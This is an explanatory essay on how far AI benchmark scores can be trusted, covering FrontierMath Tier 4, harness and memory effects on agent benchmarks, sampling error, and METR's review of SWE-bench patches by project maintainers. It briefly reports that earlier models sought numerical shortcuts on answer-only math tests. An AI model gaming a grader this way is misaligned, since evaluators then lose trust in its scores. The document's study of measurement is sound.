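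Part of the rise in scores came from fixing faulty problems. GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath as a whole. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in Tier 4, which left 43. On the new version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. If no model could have passed the 19 faulty problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of about 30 sound ones, or roughly 60%. The errors could therefore explain up to about 22 points of the jump from 38% to 83%, and better models explain the rest.

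Leaked answers are a less likely explanation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 of the 41 problems that are now private, so it must also have solved nearly all of those withheld from OpenAI.

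A test that checks only the final answer can still reward a shortcut. By the time Tier 4 was released, models had solved only three of its problems, and they had relied on correct assumptions that they hadn't properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

Agent benchmarks haven't lasted longer than static tests. FrontierMath Tier 4, a static test, took 14 months to saturate, but the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games went from 0.26% to 99.9% in about six months. Epoch's latest tests use problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of them and requires a proof that the proof-checking language Lean accepts. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). Like forecasting questions, these problems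 have no known answers when they are set, so no answer can leak until someone solves one.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in programming, web navigation, science and customer service. Their software runs hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours, and it records the cost and trace of every run. The team made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models using the same harness.

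The choice of harness affected which models did best. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so neither harness gives a neutral comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, though their accuracy differed by only two points. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, winning 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published research.

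Higher reasoning settings did not reliably improve accuracy, which was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues describe this in their abstract as reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If the setting had no effect, we would expect at least 18 such results by chance, so the result is better evidence of little effect than of harm. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was also modest, at 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning.

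The traces showed that agents had met a software problem, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. AssistantBench's instructions called for a blank answer when an agent couldn't find the information, but the harness gave agents a different way to report this. Some models therefore returned an explanation of why they hadn't answered, which the grader marked wrong.

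### Later studies of harness effects

Some later studies found even larger effects. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses. The model solved 63.5% of the tasks with a minimal harness and 34.9% with one called R2E-Gym. They also tested DeepSWE-preview, a model trained with R2E-Gym and unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark. Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with the minimal harness but by only half a point with R2E-Gym.

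Memory explains a similar difference on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out much of the game again each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

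ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, with both its standard harness and an adapter that uses OpenAI's memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | OpenAI's memory features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the standard harness but almost none with the adapter, so an evaluator's conclusion about it depends on which one they use. ARC Prize now publishes both results, because the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Static test scores also depend on prompts and settings, but not on how well a model keeps track of earlier moves, because it answers each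 question only once.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

The standard error of a score shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. For an agent with a true success rate of 70%, it is about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, 5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89, and 11 points on FrontierSWE, which has 17. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the agent's score on FrontierSWE could plausibly fall anywhere from 48% to 92%.

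Static suites make precision cheap. The table uses Song and colleagues' estimates of what each question or task costs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Test | Kind | Questions or tasks | Cost of one full run | Standard error at 70% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Static | 28,084 | $169 | 0.3 |
| GPQA | Static | 2,384 | $21 | 0.9 |
| IFEval | Static | 541 | $3 | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Agent | 500 | $595 | 2.0 |
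| GAIA | Agent | 165 | $63 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Agent | 102 | $193 | 4.5 |

IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, is as precise as SWE-bench Verified at about 1/180 of the price. Newer models can cost much more to test. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports a cost of $3,013 for running that model through an index of nine static and agent tests.

An agent's result on the same task can also change from one run to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models with two harnesses and two settings, ten times each on all 500 Verified tasks, or 60,000 runs in total. With the same setup, the best and worst of the ten passes through the tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation, because tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic can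 still change a word. One changed word early in a run can lead the agent to a different approach.

In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a business-software task on which one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the environment was reset before each run. Results on hard static problems also vary between runs. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same. The two runs used different software, which may explain part of the difference.

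Running each of *n* tasks *m* times reduces only this second kind of error. The variance of the average score is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*)

where *B* measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and *W* how much its results vary on the same task. For an agent with a true success rate *p*, the two add up to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at 70%. If 12% of tasks change result between two runs, about the rate in *WatchPoint*, *W* is half of that, or 0.06, and *B* is 0.15. The table gives the resulting standard errors in points.

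| Tasks | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 89 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 17 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

Running 89 tasks five times each gives a standard error of 4.3 points. Running 445 different tasks once each would give 2.2. Only adding tasks can reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks, and neither more tasks nor more runs will correct for a faulty grader.

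Repeated runs are still useful for measuring reliability. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the Verified tasks on average with R2E-Gym. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The higher figure matters to someone who can check the results and try again, but the lower one is more relevant when the same job must be done correctly every day.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

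METR (2026) studied whether patches that pass SWE-bench's tests would satisfy the people who run the projects. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68.

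Even after this adjustment, the approval rate was 24 points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug.

The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch, and METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. On the other hand, the maintainers were asked to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found only one where a valid patch had failed, but Aggarwal and Hu later judged the tests too strict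 on 23% of all Verified tasks. If METR's sample missed some of these cases, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

The gap between test scores and maintainers' approval rates may also change as models improve. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, more patches passed the tests, but the approval rate barely changed because maintainers still rejected them for code quality.

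METR had found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of Verified on their own. METR thinks the later study makes that result slightly less surprising. A developer who has to rewrite half the patches that pass the tests will save less time than the test score suggests.

Mathematicians have found a similar gap between correct and usable work. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) had 30 experts review AI proofs of ten research problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but the reviewers considered its citations adequate on only four. A harness built around the same model solved nine, but cost $1,888 instead of $36. Ten problems are too few to say much about the success rate, but the reviewers assessed qualities that FrontierMath's answer-checking program can't.

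A benchmark that overstates usefulness can still be valuable if it ranks agents in the right order, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collects published comparisons between agents' rankings on public and hidden tasks. In one project, the rank correlation was 0.69 for planning, with 20 entries. For execution it was −0.13, with 13 entries and a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. In another project, correlations among six agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, which suggests one agent benchmark doesn't necessarily predict another any better than a static suite would.

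### Realistic tests or simple ones

The argument for agent benchmarks is that they reveal behaviour that matters in use and that static tests can't show. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. On two science benchmarks, almost every run included a failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. Agents that recovered from a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Astra and Fable 5.1 also rank differently in mathematics and software engineering, which suggests that general ability doesn't determine which model is better at a particular kind of work.

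The argument for simpler tests is that agent benchmarks are less realistic than they appear, and harder to interpret. Epoch AI points out that SWE-bench Verified mainly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. When an agent fails, the cause may be the model, the harness, a crashed browser or the grader. A wrong answer to a single question has fewer possible causes, and an evaluator can feasibly ask thousands of questions. Song and colleagues' results suggest that well-chosen questions can reproduce most of the ranking from agent benchmarks.

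Simple tests are probably good enough to follow one model through training or to compare models of very different ability. They can't replace agent benchmarks, though, because finding out which static questions predict agent scores requires running the agents. Static scores can also stop predicting agent scores. Epoch's article on "Claudiness" raises the possibility that benchmark scores rise together mainly because developers work on everything at once, rather than because one underlying ability drives them all. In that case, a developer could improve a model's mathematics without improving its agent work, and only an agent benchmark would reveal the difference.

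Neither side has shown whether static or agent tests better predict real work. Doing so would require static scores, agent scores and expert reviews of real work for the same systems. METR's five models are too few, because a correlation of 0.8 among five models has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. Researchers would need about 27 systems to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.6. At METR's rate of about 59 reviewed patches per model, they would need about 1,600 reviews.
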